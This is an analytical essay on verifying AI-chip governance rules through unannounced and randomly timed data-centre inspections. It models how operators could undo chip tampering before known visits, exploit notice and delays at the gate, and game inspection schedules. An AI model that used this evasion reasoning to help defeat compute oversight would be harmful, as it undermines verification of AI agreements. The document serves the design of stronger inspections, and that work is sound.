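# Unannounced and randomly timed inspections against AI chip tampering that can be undone

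## Why known inspection dates fail against tampering that can be undone

In an AI chip inspection, an outside party visits a data centre to check that the owner has not altered its chips to escape a rule. The largest AI systems need thousands of these chips at once, and only a few companies can make the chips, so some proposals for national laws and international treaties would attach rules to the chips themselves. A *governed chip* is an AI chip with a safeguard, on or around it, that helps enforce rules on its use. The *operator* holds the chips and might break the rules. The *inspector* checks the chips and could be a state, an international body or an accredited auditor.

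### What safeguards do, and why someone has to check them

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed safeguards by whether they monitor the use of chips, verify a claim about it or enforce a limit on it. One would count the arithmetic operations that a chip performs, so that nobody could train a model beyond an agreed size unnoticed. Another would locate a chip by timing its replies to servers at known places, since no signal travels faster than light. Other proposals would slow the links between chips, making them harder to join into a large cluster, or make a chip stop working unless a regulator renews its licence. Safeguards can also sit outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that would copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that would record power use, so that an inspector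 could compare both with what the operator declared.

All this equipment is in the operator's building, where the operator may have months alone with it. Baker and colleagues expect that states will probably be able to get round both the on-chip and off-chip devices until research progresses substantially. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) assess secure enclosures, the casings that protect a chip and its safeguard from physical interference. Based on published work, they judge the best enclosures very difficult to defeat, but think a state could probably do it, at a cost per chip that is hard to estimate.

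Since nobody can promise a chip that resists every attack, some designers settle for one that shows when somebody has attacked it. A *tamper-responsive* enclosure senses a break-in and reacts, for instance by permanently disabling the chip. A *tamper-evident* enclosure only preserves signs of the break-in for someone to find later. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence useful where inspectors can reach the chips and nobody needs to stop misuse at once. A tamper-evident enclosure may also be quicker to build, because it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Ansari favours the same standard on grounds of cost, arguing that a safeguard should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and other private actors, and should leave detectable evidence if a state attacks its own chips.

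Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access to data centres can often replace chip mechanisms that are not ready yet. Proposals that rely on technology also include inspections. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends location signals backed by physical inspections to follow up leads.

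The reliance on evidence has a weak point, which is that the evidence has to survive until somebody looks.

### Lasting traces and reversible violations

A *lasting trace* is evidence of a past violation that remains until inspectors find it. Examples include a broken seal that the operator cannot replace and a record that the safeguard has already sent out of the building. A *reversible violation* is tampering that the operator can undo so that inspectors later find nothing.

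Some changes can be undone because a chip's behaviour depends not only on its circuits but also on code and settings stored in the chip or in the machines around it. A cut circuit stays cut, but an operator can restore the original code, which may leave the chip in the same state as one that nobody touched. Petrie and Aarne point out that people can easily modify or replace ordinary software. Firmware, the code that controls a device at the lowest level, is harder to change on chips that accept only versions with the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, but Petrie and Aarne do not regard signed firmware as secure against physical attack.

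Whether tampering leaves a lasting trace depends on the operator's skill as well as the kind of change. A seal reveals tampering only if the operator cannot open and reseal it cleanly, and Petrie and Aarne mention Cold War seals that experts can apparently defeat. They doubt that an operator could do this to a large share of a data centre's chips without somebody noticing. Ansari also thinks it economically implausible, even for a state, to physically alter thousands of chips one at a time. These arguments apply less to code changes, which an operator can copy from chip to chip, so the changes that are easiest to undo may also be the easiest to make on a large scale.

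The International Atomic Energy Agency splits the probability of detection into two parts in its safeguards glossary. The first is the probability that inspectors perform a check while evidence of the event exists, which depends on how often they check and how long the evidence lasts. The second is the probability that such a check recognises the evidence. A lasting trace will still be there at the next visit, however late, so the first probability eventually reaches 100%. If the violation is reversible, the operator chooses when to remove the evidence, and an operator who knows the date of the visit can reduce the first probability to zero.

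The operator keeps what it gained from the modified chips even after restoring them. If it used them to train a forbidden model, it still has the model after every chip is back in its approved state.

### Eighty-seven days in every ninety

Suppose the operator of a data centre with 50,000 governed chips secretly modifies 4,800 of them. Suppose also that modifying the chips takes 2 days, restoring them takes 1 day, and a year has 360 days. A violation with 27 days of illicit use then lasts 30 days. All these figures are illustrative assumptions.

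The inspector visits every 90 days, and the operator knows the dates. After each visit, the operator spends two days modifying 4,800 of its 50,000 chips, uses them for illicit work for 87 days, and restores them on the last day before the next visit. The inspector then finds all 50,000 chips in order. Over a year with four visits, the operator passes every inspection and gets 348 days of illicit use from the 4,800 chips, or about 1.67 million chip-days.

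More thorough visits do not help. Even if the inspector examined all 50,000 chips with perfect instruments, they would find nothing, because the operator would have restored the modified chips before the visit. Evasion also takes up little of the data centre's capacity. If the 4,800 chips stand idle during modification and restoration, the operator loses 14,400 of the 4.5 million chip-days in each interval, or 0.32%.

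More frequent visits help only slowly. Each known visit costs the operator 3 days of illicit use, so *n* evenly spaced visits a year leave 360 − 3*n* days:

| Known visits per year | Days between visits | Days of illicit use per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 | 348 |
| 12 | 30 | 324 |
| 36 | 10 | 252 |
| 60 | 6 | 180 |
| 120 | 3 | 0 |

The inspector would have to come every six days to halve the illicit use and every three days to end it. If the tampering left a lasting trace, the same four visits a year would be far more effective. An operator who started right after one visit would have at most 88 days of illicit use before a competent inspector discovered the violation at the next visit.

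### Notice and timing are separate choices

The IAEA defines "unannounced" and "random" inspections separately, though people often use these words and "surprise" interchangeably. Under the standard type of safeguards agreement, the agency announces ordinary routine inspections at least 24 hours ahead at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and a week ahead elsewhere. A *short-notice* inspection comes with less warning than that. In an *unannounced* inspection, the state receives no notice before the inspectors arrive. A *random* inspection takes place on a date chosen by chance, and the definition doesn't limit how much warning the state may get. The agency calls an inspection that is both short-notice and random a *short notice random inspection*.

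Notice concerns how long before the visit the operator learns of it from the inspector. Timing concerns how well the operator can guess the date without being told. An inspector who never calls ahead but always turns up in the last week of the quarter makes unannounced visits that any operator can prepare for. So does one who must make four visits a year and never returns within two months of the last, because the operator can then count on two safe months after each. The opposite mistake is to draw the date by lot and then send the operator a letter a week before. In the example, where restoration takes a day, the kinds of visit compare as follows:

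| Kind of visit | What the operator knows | What happens to a reversible violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date, announced | The date, from the start | The operator restores the chips in time |
| Fixed date, unannounced | The date, from the pattern of past visits | The operator restores the chips in time |
| Random date, a week's notice | The date, a week ahead | The operator restores the chips in time |
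| Random date, no notice | Nothing until the inspector arrives | The inspector can find chips still in their modified state |

Even the last kind of visit can fail if it falls between two violations or if the inspector checks only unmodified chips. Choosing chips at random during a visit is a useful separate precaution, but it doesn't hide the date.

Some inspections are prompted by suspicion rather than scheduled or randomly timed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) reproduces a control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology under which an organisation may look for tampering at random, at a set frequency, or when there are signs of a need, such as changed packaging or a staff member's return from a high-risk destination. But an operator who can erase every trace of tampering between visits may give the inspector little cause for suspicion.

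Lawmakers can easily leave the timing of inspections open. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed a text of the Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, that counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the acceptable security mechanisms. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the word "periodic" does not require random dates or short notice, so a firm could move incriminating objects off the site before the auditors came. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the 90-day example supports the objection, because an inspector could meet the "periodic" requirement with a timetable that never catches a reversible violation.

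### Some terms from game theory

The best date for a visit depends on what the operator will do, and the operator's best plan depends on when the visits come. Game theory is the mathematics of situations like this. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces its use for inspections to the arms control problems of the 1960s.

A *strategy* is a full plan of action. For example, the inspector's strategy might be to visit on days 90, 180, 270 and 360. The operator's best response is to modify the chips after each visit and restore them the day before the next. A *mixed strategy* is a plan to choose among actions at random with set probabilities.

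A two-month example shows how random timing helps. Suppose the inspector can make one visit in that period, and the operator wants to commit one violation, which fills one of the months. The operator receives no notice, and a visit in the same month as the violation always finds it. If the operator knows which month the inspector has picked, the operator commits the violation in the other month and is never caught. Suppose instead that the inspector picks the first month with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*. An operator who knows *p* will choose the month with the smaller probability of a visit, so the chance of detection is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. That chance is largest when *p* is one half, so an inspector who tosses a fair coin catches the violation half the time, whichever month the operator chooses.

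An *equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the two-month case, the operator and the inspector each choose a month by tossing a fair coin. If the operator favoured one month, the inspector would do better to visit that month, and if the inspector favoured one, the operator would avoid it.

In a *zero-sum game*, one side gains exactly what the other loses. The two-month case is zero-sum if both sides care only about the chance of detection. Real inspections are rarely zero-sum, since an inspector who catches a violation would usually prefer that it had never happened, and a false accusation can hurt both sides. The zero-sum version is still useful because it gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the operator's motives. An inspector who decides by coin toss has a one-half chance of detection whichever month the operator chooses.

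*Commitment* means that the inspector announces a rule beforehand and is bound to follow it. Avenhaus and his co-authors call this leadership and consider it a natural fit for inspections. The inspector can safely publish the rule "we toss a fair coin" because the operator still does not know how the coin will fall. Being bound by the rule matters as much as publishing it. Without a binding rule, an inspector who expects the operator to comply is tempted to skip the visit to save its cost, and an operator who foresees this has a reason to cheat.

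An inspection schedule can deter violations, by making the chance of detection and the penalty large enough that a violation isn't worthwhile, and it can detect violations soon enough for somebody to intervene before the operator gets much use out of the chips. Known visits every 90 days do neither if the violation is reversible. If the violation leaves a lasting trace, the visits are certain to detect it, which may be enough to deter a company that fears a large fine. But a state that wants a particular model quickly and is willing to be found out afterwards might accept certain detection in return for 88 days of illicit use.

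## Setting the notice period against the time needed to restore the chips

A randomly timed inspection can catch reversible tampering only if the operator cannot finish restoring the chips before the inspector reaches them. The notice period (*N*) runs from when the operator learns of the visit until the inspector examines the first chip. The restoration time (*R*) is how long the operator needs to return tampered chips to a state that passes inspection. Whether the notice period is short enough depends almost entirely on whether *N* is less than *R*.

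### The exposure window

In a reversible violation, the operator spends time *T* modifying the chips, *U* using them and *R* restoring them. In the example of the 50,000-chip data centre, the assumed values are 2, 27 and 1 days. The *exposure window* (*E*) is the period during which announcing an inspection would let the inspector see the violation. If the inspector comes without warning, the arrival counts as the announcement.

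The derivation below is original and not based on a published model. It assumes that the operator commits one violation and cannot foresee the announcement. If the operator has not started the violation when the inspection is announced, they wait until the inspector has gone. If they have started, they stop and immediately begin restoring the chips. Restoration takes the full time *R*, however far the violation has progressed. The inspector checks every chip on arrival and recognises any that the operator has not restored.

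Measure time from the start of modification, and suppose the announcement comes at time *a*.

- If *a* is before 0, the operator postpones the violation and the inspector finds nothing.
- If *a* falls between 0 and *T* + *U*, the operator finishes restoring at *a* + *R*. The inspector reaches the chips at *a* + *N*, and so sees the violation only if *N* is shorter than *R*.
- If *a* falls in the restoration stage, the work ends at *T* + *U* + *R* regardless of the announcement. The inspector sees the violation only if *a* + *N* comes before that.

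Putting the cases together gives

*E* = *T* + *U* + *R* − *N* when *N* is shorter than *R*, and *E* = 0 otherwise.

In the example the window is 30 days without notice, 29.5 days with 12 hours' notice and zero with 24 hours' notice.

The chance that an announcement falls within a window depends on how the dates are drawn. Under a constant-hazard schedule, the chance of an announcement is the same every day, regardless of what has happened before. With an average of three visits in a 360-day year, the rate is 1/120 per day, and the chance of at least one announcement in a window of *E* days is 1 − exp(−*E*/120). The inspector's chance of catching the violation is then 22.1% without notice, 21.8% with 12 hours' notice and zero with 24 hours' notice.

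### Why detection falls off a cliff

Giving 12 hours of notice lowers the inspector's chance of detecting the tampering by 0.3 percentage points, while giving 24 hours lowers it to zero. Notice shorter than *R*, the time needed to restore the chips, helps only an operator who is already restoring them and can finish before the inspector arrives. If the announcement comes during the 29 days of modification and use, even 23 hours is too short. With 24 hours, the operator can restore the chips in time on any of those days, so the window for detection falls from 29 days to nothing.

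An inspector can therefore give some notice and lose almost nothing, which may be worth doing if it makes visits easier for operators to accept. But if the inspector overestimates *R*, the inspections can miss the tampering entirely. If the inspector gives 12 hours' notice, believing that restoration takes 24, and the operator has cut it to 11, the inspector will find the chips in order at every visit. A compliant data centre would produce the same results, so they wouldn't reveal the mistake.

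The calculation can include uncertainty about *R*. Suppose the inspector gives 12 hours' notice and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the operator can restore everything in that time. The overall chance of detection is then about three quarters of 21.8%, or 16%. It makes sense to set notice well below the shortest plausible restoration time, since cutting a few hours of notice lowers the chance of detection only slightly, while allowing a few hours too many may eliminate it.

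### Restoring thousands of chips

With 4,800 modified chips, restoration is a long series of small jobs. Assume a crew that restores 200 chips an hour, which gives the 24 hours of the example. If the announcement comes while the operator is using the chips, the inspector finds the following:

| Notice | Chips still modified | Share of all 50,000 chips | Chance of catching the violation if the inspector checks every chip |
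|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,800 | 9.6% | 22.1% |
| 12 hours | 2,400 | 4.8% | 21.8% |
| 23 hours | 200 | 0.4% | 21.5% |
| 24 hours | 0 | 0% | 0% |

An inspector who checks every chip can detect the tampering if the notice period is shorter than 24 hours, because finding one modified chip is enough. If the inspector checks only a sample, the chance of detection starts falling before the notice period reaches 24 hours, because 200 modified chips among 50,000 are much easier to miss than 4,800.

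The last column slightly overstates the chance of detection. If the operator modifies chips at a steady pace, there are only a few to restore when an inspection is announced early in the two days of modification. With 12 hours' notice, the operator could then escape detection if the announcement came at any time on the first day, which cuts the window to 28.5 days and the chance of detection to 21.1%.

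The operator can also shorten *R*. Doubling the crew would halve it to 12 hours, but more people could then report the tampering. Baker and colleagues point out that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are.

Modifying fewer chips is the cheaper option for the operator. An operator who always gets 12 hours' notice can keep 2,400 chips modified all year at no risk, because the crew can restore that many in time. With two hours' notice, the limit would be 400. An inspector can use the same calculation to set the notice period, after deciding how many modified chips are tolerable. If fewer than 1,000 modified chips would do little harm, and no crew could restore more than 200 an hour, notice has to stay under five hours. The calculation fails for changes that an operator can reverse on all the chips at once, because the restoration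 time *R* then no longer grows with the number of chips.

### Missing estimates of restoration time

A limited search found no published estimate of how long an operator would need to restore tampered AI chips, and no model of what an operator can conceal during notice. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a game-theoretic study of nuclear inspections in the European Union, discusses concealment during notice but does not model it. It distinguishes visits with one to a few days' notice from visits with none, and notes that modelling the difference would require assumptions about what the operator can camouflage in the meantime. Avenhaus and Krieger write that this "goes beyond the scope of our study" and treat both kinds of visit as unannounced. They classify possible models by four kinds of assumption, such as whether inspectors can come at any time or only on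 set dates, but none of the 36 resulting combinations involves notice.

The omission does little harm in one of their two main cases, a store for spent nuclear fuel. The evidence there is a broken seal on a cask, which would still be broken after two days' notice. For AI chips, the same omission could leave out the whole problem, which is that an operator might restore the chips before inspectors arrive.

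Work on AI agreements has not compared the length of notice with the time an operator needs to undo tampering. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends that chip inspections often be short-notice and randomly timed, partly to prevent cover-ups, but does not compare these two times. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, review eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include *challenge inspections*, which a party can request at a site it suspects. The review has no category for notice or restoration time.

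One possible reason is that some researchers expect tampering to leave lasting traces. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on the training of large AI models, assumes that most attacks on chip hardware do physical damage that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection. If that is right, *R* is effectively infinite for those attacks and the length of notice hardly matters. It could still matter for changes to code and settings, which the assumption does not cover.

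An inspector could get a first estimate of *R* by timing a skilled crew as it restores chips on a test rack. The true *R* might be shorter, because the operator can practise. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that attackers can rehearse in secret on replicas of the equipment and use only the methods that have proved reliable.

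### Delay at the gate counts as notice

The notice period lasts until the inspector examines the first chip, which may be long after the inspector reaches the building. Guards check papers, someone has to find an escort, and the operator may insist on a safety briefing or dispute which instruments the inspector can bring in. At 200 chips an hour, a crew that starts work when the inspector arrives restores 600 chips during a three-hour briefing.

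Inspection law in other fields allows for delays of this length. The verification annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reprinted in a South African collection of statutes under *Implementation of Geneva Conventions Act, 2012* (2012), allows up to three hours for the briefing and discussion of the inspection plan after a challenge inspection team arrives at certain declared facilities. At another class of declared facilities, access may start as late as 12 hours after arrival, by which time the crew in the example would have restored half the chips. The US chemical weapons rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, give a facility four hours after notification to consent to an inspection before the government seeks a warrant, which takes more time to obtain.

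Such delays can make an otherwise safe notice period too long. If restoring the chips takes 24 hours, 20 hours' formal notice leaves a four-hour margin, and a four-hour delay at the gate uses all of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow 24 hours between the call for a challenge inspection and access, which in this example leaves no margin even without a delay. The treaty's Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, so a suspected government with an ally on the council might hear of it even earlier. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. That might catch an operator carrying chips away, but a crew restoring them indoors would not need to leave.

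The operator also has more time to restore chips that the inspector reaches late in a visit. Avenhaus and Krieger estimate that checking a seal in a fuel store takes about five minutes, and that a one-day visit may leave only two to three hours for checking. If chip checks went at the same pace, the operator would have almost three hours longer to restore the last chip of a three-hour session than the first, and a crew could use that time in rooms the inspector had not yet reached. Baker suggests that inspectors watch the exits of rooms so that nobody can move hidden chips to avoid them. To prevent restoration, inspectors would also have to keep staff away from the machines. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* gives another option, which is to take the selected chips to a neutral site. The operator can no longer restore them once the inspector has them.

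An agreement could limit the delay by capping the time between inspectors arriving and reaching the first chip, and by having them take safety training in a yearly course elsewhere. It would also need a penalty for stalling. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusing to cooperate as a violation in itself. It could also count as a violation if an operator keeps inspectors waiting beyond the cap.

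### Changes that take minutes to undo

Suppose an operator can reverse a change on every chip in ten minutes. An inspector will probably need longer than that to get from the gate to the racks, so the notice period *N* exceeds the restoration time *R* even in an unannounced inspection. The exposure window is then zero, so no visit has any chance of detecting the change, and adding more visits does not help.

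An unannounced visit therefore works best against tampering that takes many hours to reverse, such as changes that require someone to handle each machine. If an operator can reverse the change from a keyboard, the inspector has to rely on evidence that exists before the visit begins.

### What longer notice still does

Inspectors who give more notice than the operator needs to restore the chips will not find a reversible violation, but they will interrupt it. An operator with a week's notice can use the chips for six more days and restore them on the seventh, but has to modify them again after the visit. Not counting the visit itself, the operator loses the same three days as with a visit on a known date, so three such visits use up 2.5% of the year. A violation that would have lasted 30 days lasts 33 if one announcement interrupts it.

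The operator loses much more if it cannot save the work and resume it later. An interruption on the last day would then waste all 27 days of use. But developers of large AI models routinely save their progress during training, so an inspector should not count on a loss this large.

Interruptions also give the operator more chances to make mistakes. If one restoration in 10,000 failed without the operator noticing (an illustrative rate), a round of 4,800 would leave at least one faulty chip 38% of the time. An inspector might try to create more of these chances without carrying out more inspections, by announcing extra visits and then cancelling them, since a cheating operator would have to restore the chips each time. But honest operators would also have to prepare for the cancelled visits, and might soon object.

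### Slower restoration and a watched notice period

Where an inspector has to give notice or cannot enter quickly, safeguards can make restoration slower or leave a record of it. A seal that the operator cannot replace makes *R* infinite for anything behind it. Petrie and Aarne outline a project to fit tamper-evident enclosures to chips in existing data centres within one to three years, requiring an estimated 2 to 10 person-years of work or more. The project would begin with a study of how data centres maintain their machines, followed by a survey of seals, locks and cameras. Maintenance matters because technicians have innocent reasons to open machines, and an inspector must be able to tell a repair from a violation.

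*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a safeguard that responds to tampering by deleting a cryptographic key the chip needs to start. If only an outside party can issue a new key, the operator cannot restore the chip without help, however much notice an inspection gives. The same paper cautions that an attacker may look for weak points where the chip connects to other components instead of attacking the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart estimate that tamper-responsive chips are one to five years away.

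An operator with spare chips might show the inspector untouched chips instead of restoring the modified ones. Scher and Thiergart propose giving each chip an identity that is hard to forge, and warn that plain serial numbers would not stop a determined cheater.

Cameras can record restoration, though they do not slow it down. Scher and Thiergart suggest aiming them at the chips to show that nobody removes, adds or modifies any. Baker and colleagues add that the cameras could be tamper-evident, with inspectors checking them on site. Avenhaus and Krieger report that the IAEA gives 24 hours' notice at sites where surveillance covers the time between the notice and the inspector's arrival. Cameras are much less useful against remote changes, which may not be visible.

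Logs can cover that case if the operator cannot rewrite them. Ansari notes that AI chips already count their own operations, but considers these counters weak against a hostile operator because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. Cankaya would instead place simple devices on the network links of groups of servers. Each device computes hashes of the traffic and immediately sends them to the inspector. These hashes are short fingerprints that no longer match the data if anyone alters it. The operator stores the data, and the inspector can later pick hashes at random and demand the matching data to examine in a secure environment at the data centre. An operator who cannot produce it fails the test.

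Restoring the chips would not remove these fingerprints, so illicit use could leave a lasting trace even if the modification did not. However, the devices monitor only traffic into and out of each group of servers, not the faster links inside it. Cankaya also warns that a mismatch may come from a technical fault, so the parties need an agreed procedure for telling faults from cheating.

An agreement could also forbid anyone to service the machines or change their software between the announcement and the inspection. In a mild form of this freeze, jobs already running would continue, so the burden on honest operators would be small. Inspectors would need cameras and logs to check that the staff obeyed, because an operator who is already cheating has little reason to respect one more rule. With this monitoring in place, restoring chips during the notice period would leave a lasting trace, so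 the inspector could give more notice.

A stricter freeze would switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten describe this as a fallback where other verification cannot give enough assurance, with continuous checks that the hardware stays off. If all 50,000 chips were switched off for 12 hours three times a year, the operator would lose 75,000 chip-days, or 0.41% of the year's capacity, and would also have to stop and restart jobs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that hardware is vulnerable if its safeguards stop working whenever the power is off, so a strict freeze might give the operator 12 unmonitored hours unless the safeguards have a separate power supply.

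## Choosing dates when tampering leaves a lasting trace

When tampering leaves a lasting trace, how much notice inspectors give hardly matters, but the visit dates still matter because they determine how long a violation runs before inspectors find it.

Most of the game theory written for nuclear safeguards deals with violations that leave a lasting trace. In the standard model, the inspector carries out a full check at the start and end of each period, usually a year, and these checks are certain to find any violation. Between them, the inspector makes a set number of shorter visits, and the operator knows how many. The operator starts one violation, and any later visit can find it. The operator tries to maximize the time between the start of the violation and its detection, while the inspector tries to minimize it.

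A fuller model would also need figures for what the operator gains from a violation and loses if caught. Nobody has estimated these for nuclear safeguards, so Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, use the delay as a second-best measure. They also assume that the operator will cheat, and defend this by comparing it to airport security, where staff check every bag without suspecting any particular passenger.

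The 36 models in their 2010 classification come from combining the following assumptions:

| Assumption | Options |
|---|---|
| Planning | Both sides fix their dates in advance; both decide as they go; or only the operator decides as it goes |
| Possible dates | Any time; or only certain dates |
| The inspector's aim | Detection as early as possible; or detection before a deadline |
| Errors | None; missed violations; or missed violations and false alarms |

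### One visit at an unknown date

Diamond solved the central game of this kind in 1982, following earlier work on machines that fail unnoticed. As Avenhaus and Krieger present it, the inspector has one visit in a period of length *t*₀. The operator picks a date *s* to start the violation and the inspector picks a date *t* to visit, neither knowing the other's choice. If the visit comes after the start, the violation lasts *t* − *s*. If the visit comes before the start, the violation lasts until the full check at the end of the period, or *t*₀ − *s*.

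Suppose the inspector always comes on day 180 of a 360-day year. The operator can start tampering on the first day or right after the visit, and has 180 days either way. Any other fixed date leaves a longer gap on one side, so the operator can always get at least half the year. But if the operator always starts on the same date, the inspector can come just afterwards and keep the delay to a minimum. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, uses this conflict to prove that no pair of fixed dates is an equilibrium.

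The inspector therefore needs to draw the date so that no starting day is better for the operator than any other. Suppose that on day *s* the operator considers waiting one more day. If the visit has already happened, waiting shortens the violation by a day, because the date of the year-end check is fixed. If the visit is still to come, waiting also shortens the violation by a day, unless the visit falls on day *s* itself. In that case, an operator who had already started would be caught, while one who had waited could tamper undetected for the rest of the year, *t*₀ − *s*. The gain and the loss balance if the chance of a visit on day *s*, given that it has not happened before then, is 1/(*t*₀ − *s*).

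That chance is 1 in 360 at the start of the year and 1 in 180 at the middle. Adding up the chances for each day gives a probability of ln(*t*₀/(*t*₀ − *t*)) that the visit has taken place by day *t*. This probability reaches 100% on day 228, which is *t*₀(1 − 1/e), where e is about 2.718.

The average delay is then *t*₀/e, or 132 days, whichever day up to day 228 the operator chooses to start. An operator who starts on day 100, for example, has a 33% chance that the visit is already over, and the violation then runs for 260 days. Otherwise the visit comes an average of 71 days later, so the overall average is still 132 days. The operator also does best by choosing at random, starting on the first day with a probability of 37% and otherwise on a random day up to day 228.

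### Why the inspector stays away late in the year

The inspector never comes in the last 132 days of the year, and knowing this does not help the operator. A violation that starts on day 228 runs for 132 days before the year-end check finds it, which is no better for the operator than starting earlier, and one that starts later runs for less time. A visit during those days would use up the inspector's only chance on a period that the year-end check already covers.

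This holds only if the year-end check is certain to find the violation. If the check could miss it, a violation that began late in the year might continue into the next, and the inspector could no longer skip unannounced inspections in the last months.

### Drawing the date

Diamond found a way to draw the date from a single random number. The inspector has a computer pick a number *u* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and visits on day

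*t* = *t*₀ × (1 − exp(−*u*)).

In a 360-day year, *u* = 0.25 gives day 80, *u* = 0.5 gives day 142 and *u* = 0.75 gives day 190. A quarter of the draws fall in the first 80 days and another quarter fall in the 38 days between day 190 and day 228. Each day is therefore more likely to be drawn than the day before it, until day 228, after which there are no visits.

Avenhaus and Krieger point out that such a formula can produce a visit at 2:17 on a Sunday morning, when the inspector may not be able to get in. They suggest moving the visit to the nearest practicable date. Restricting the choice of dates adds little to the average delay unless very few dates remain. With 100 possible dates, evenly spread over the year, Krieger finds an average delay of 0.371 of the year, against 0.368 with a free choice. The average rises to 0.392 (141 days) with 12 dates and 0.458 (165 days) with three.

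### Known and random dates compared

If the operator knows the dates, the inspector does best to space the visits evenly. With *k* visits, the longest possible delay is then *t*₀/(*k* + 1). Diamond's method extends to any number of visits, and the gain from randomness grows with the number:

| Visits per year, besides the year-end check | Delay with known, evenly spaced dates | Average delay with random dates |
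|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 of the year (180 days) | 0.37 (132 days) |
| 2 | 0.33 (120 days) | 0.21 (77 days) |
| 3 | 0.25 (90 days) | 0.15 (54 days) |
| 12 | 0.08 (28 days) | 0.04 (15 days) |

The last random figure uses Diamond's approximation for many visits, *t*₀/(2*k* + 2/3), which is about half the delay under known dates. An operator who knows the dates starts right after a visit and has the whole interval until the next one, while an operator who doesn't know them starts partway through an interval and has about half of it left on average.

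However, the two columns measure different things. A known visit on day 180 guarantees that no violation lasts longer than 180 days. The random visit makes the average violation shorter but doesn't guarantee that limit, and a violation that starts on the first day has a 31% chance of lasting more than 180 days. An inspector who cannot tolerate even an occasional long violation may prefer the known date.

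### Visits that miss violations, and false alarms

An inspector who checks only some of the chips can miss the tampered ones. Let *b* be the chance that a visit misses a violation that has already begun. With one visit, the average delay becomes

*t*₀ × exp(−(1 − *b*)),

and the rule for the date becomes *t* = *t*₀ × (1 − exp(−(1 − *b*)*u*)). If the visit misses one violation in five, the delay rises from 132 days to 162. If it misses half, the delay is 218 days, and if it misses all of them, only the year-end check is left and the delay is the full 360 days.

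Less reliable visits should also come earlier. With *b* at one half, the last possible date moves from day 228 to day 142. If a visit might miss the violation anyway, an operator gains less by waiting for it to pass and is more inclined to start at once.

More visits can make up for less thorough ones, but they can take more work in total. Avenhaus and Krieger consider a store of 100 sealed casks, one of which has a broken seal, with three possible visiting dates in the year. The inspector can bring the average delay down to half a year by checking 84 seals in one visit, 50 in each of two visits or 46 in each of three. The total rises from 84 to 100 to 138 seals, and each extra visit adds travel and paperwork.

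False alarms cause a different problem, because they can reveal that no tests remain. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) models a factory that may secretly pollute a river and an inspector who tests once per period. The operator notices the test only if it raises an alarm, and further investigation then shows whether the alarm was justified. After a false alarm, the operator knows the period's only test is over and starts polluting immediately.

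In their model, false alarms add surprisingly little delay. For the 360-day year, their formula gives an average delay of 135 days if one in ten tests on an innocent operator raises a false alarm and no test misses a violation, compared with 132 days without false alarms. But the calculation leaves out the cost of investigating a false alarm and the harm to relations between the two sides, which for rival states could matter more than three days of delay.

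### An operator who watches the visits

In Diamond's model, the operator chooses a starting date in advance and sticks to it. That may be realistic when an inspector reads instruments remotely and the operator doesn't know when. It is unrealistic for a visit to a data centre, because staff will notice the inspectors and can tell management when the visit is over.

An operator who can wait for the visit before tampering can exploit Diamond's schedule. If the rule above is used to draw one visit a year, that visit comes on day 132 on average. An operator who starts right after the inspectors leave then has an average of 228 days, which is worse for the inspector than the 180 days under a known date.

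A second visit does not solve this problem, because Diamond's method derives all the dates from the same random number. If the first of two visits comes on day 78, the second must come on day 233, and an operator who knows the method can work that out. By waiting for the first visit and then choosing the longer of the two remaining gaps, the operator gets an average of about 158 days. If the two visits were known to fall on days 120 and 240, the operator would get only 120 days.

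Avenhaus and Krieger treat this situation in their *hybrid-sequential* models. The inspector fixes all the dates at the start of the year. The operator decides at the start whether to begin a violation at once, and if it waits, it decides again after each visit. With *k* visits, the best average delay that the inspector can secure is

*t*₀/(1 + *k*(1 − *b*)).

If visits never miss tampering, this delay equals the delay under known, evenly spaced dates. The inspector can announce the dates without losing anything. Avenhaus and Krieger admit this result may surprise readers of a study on unannounced inspections.

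If visits sometimes miss violations, the best dates are still evenly spaced, but with a longer gap before the year-end check. With three visits that each miss half of all violations, the inspector should come on days 72, 144 and 216. The operator then has an average of 144 days before detection, whether it starts on the first day or right after any visit.

The formula also changes the advice on how thorough each visit should be. In the store with 100 casks, 1 − *b* is the share of seals that the inspector checks in a visit, so the delay depends only on the total number of checks in the year. One visit that checks 78 seals gives the same delay as two that check 39 each, so the inspector can choose whichever is cheaper.

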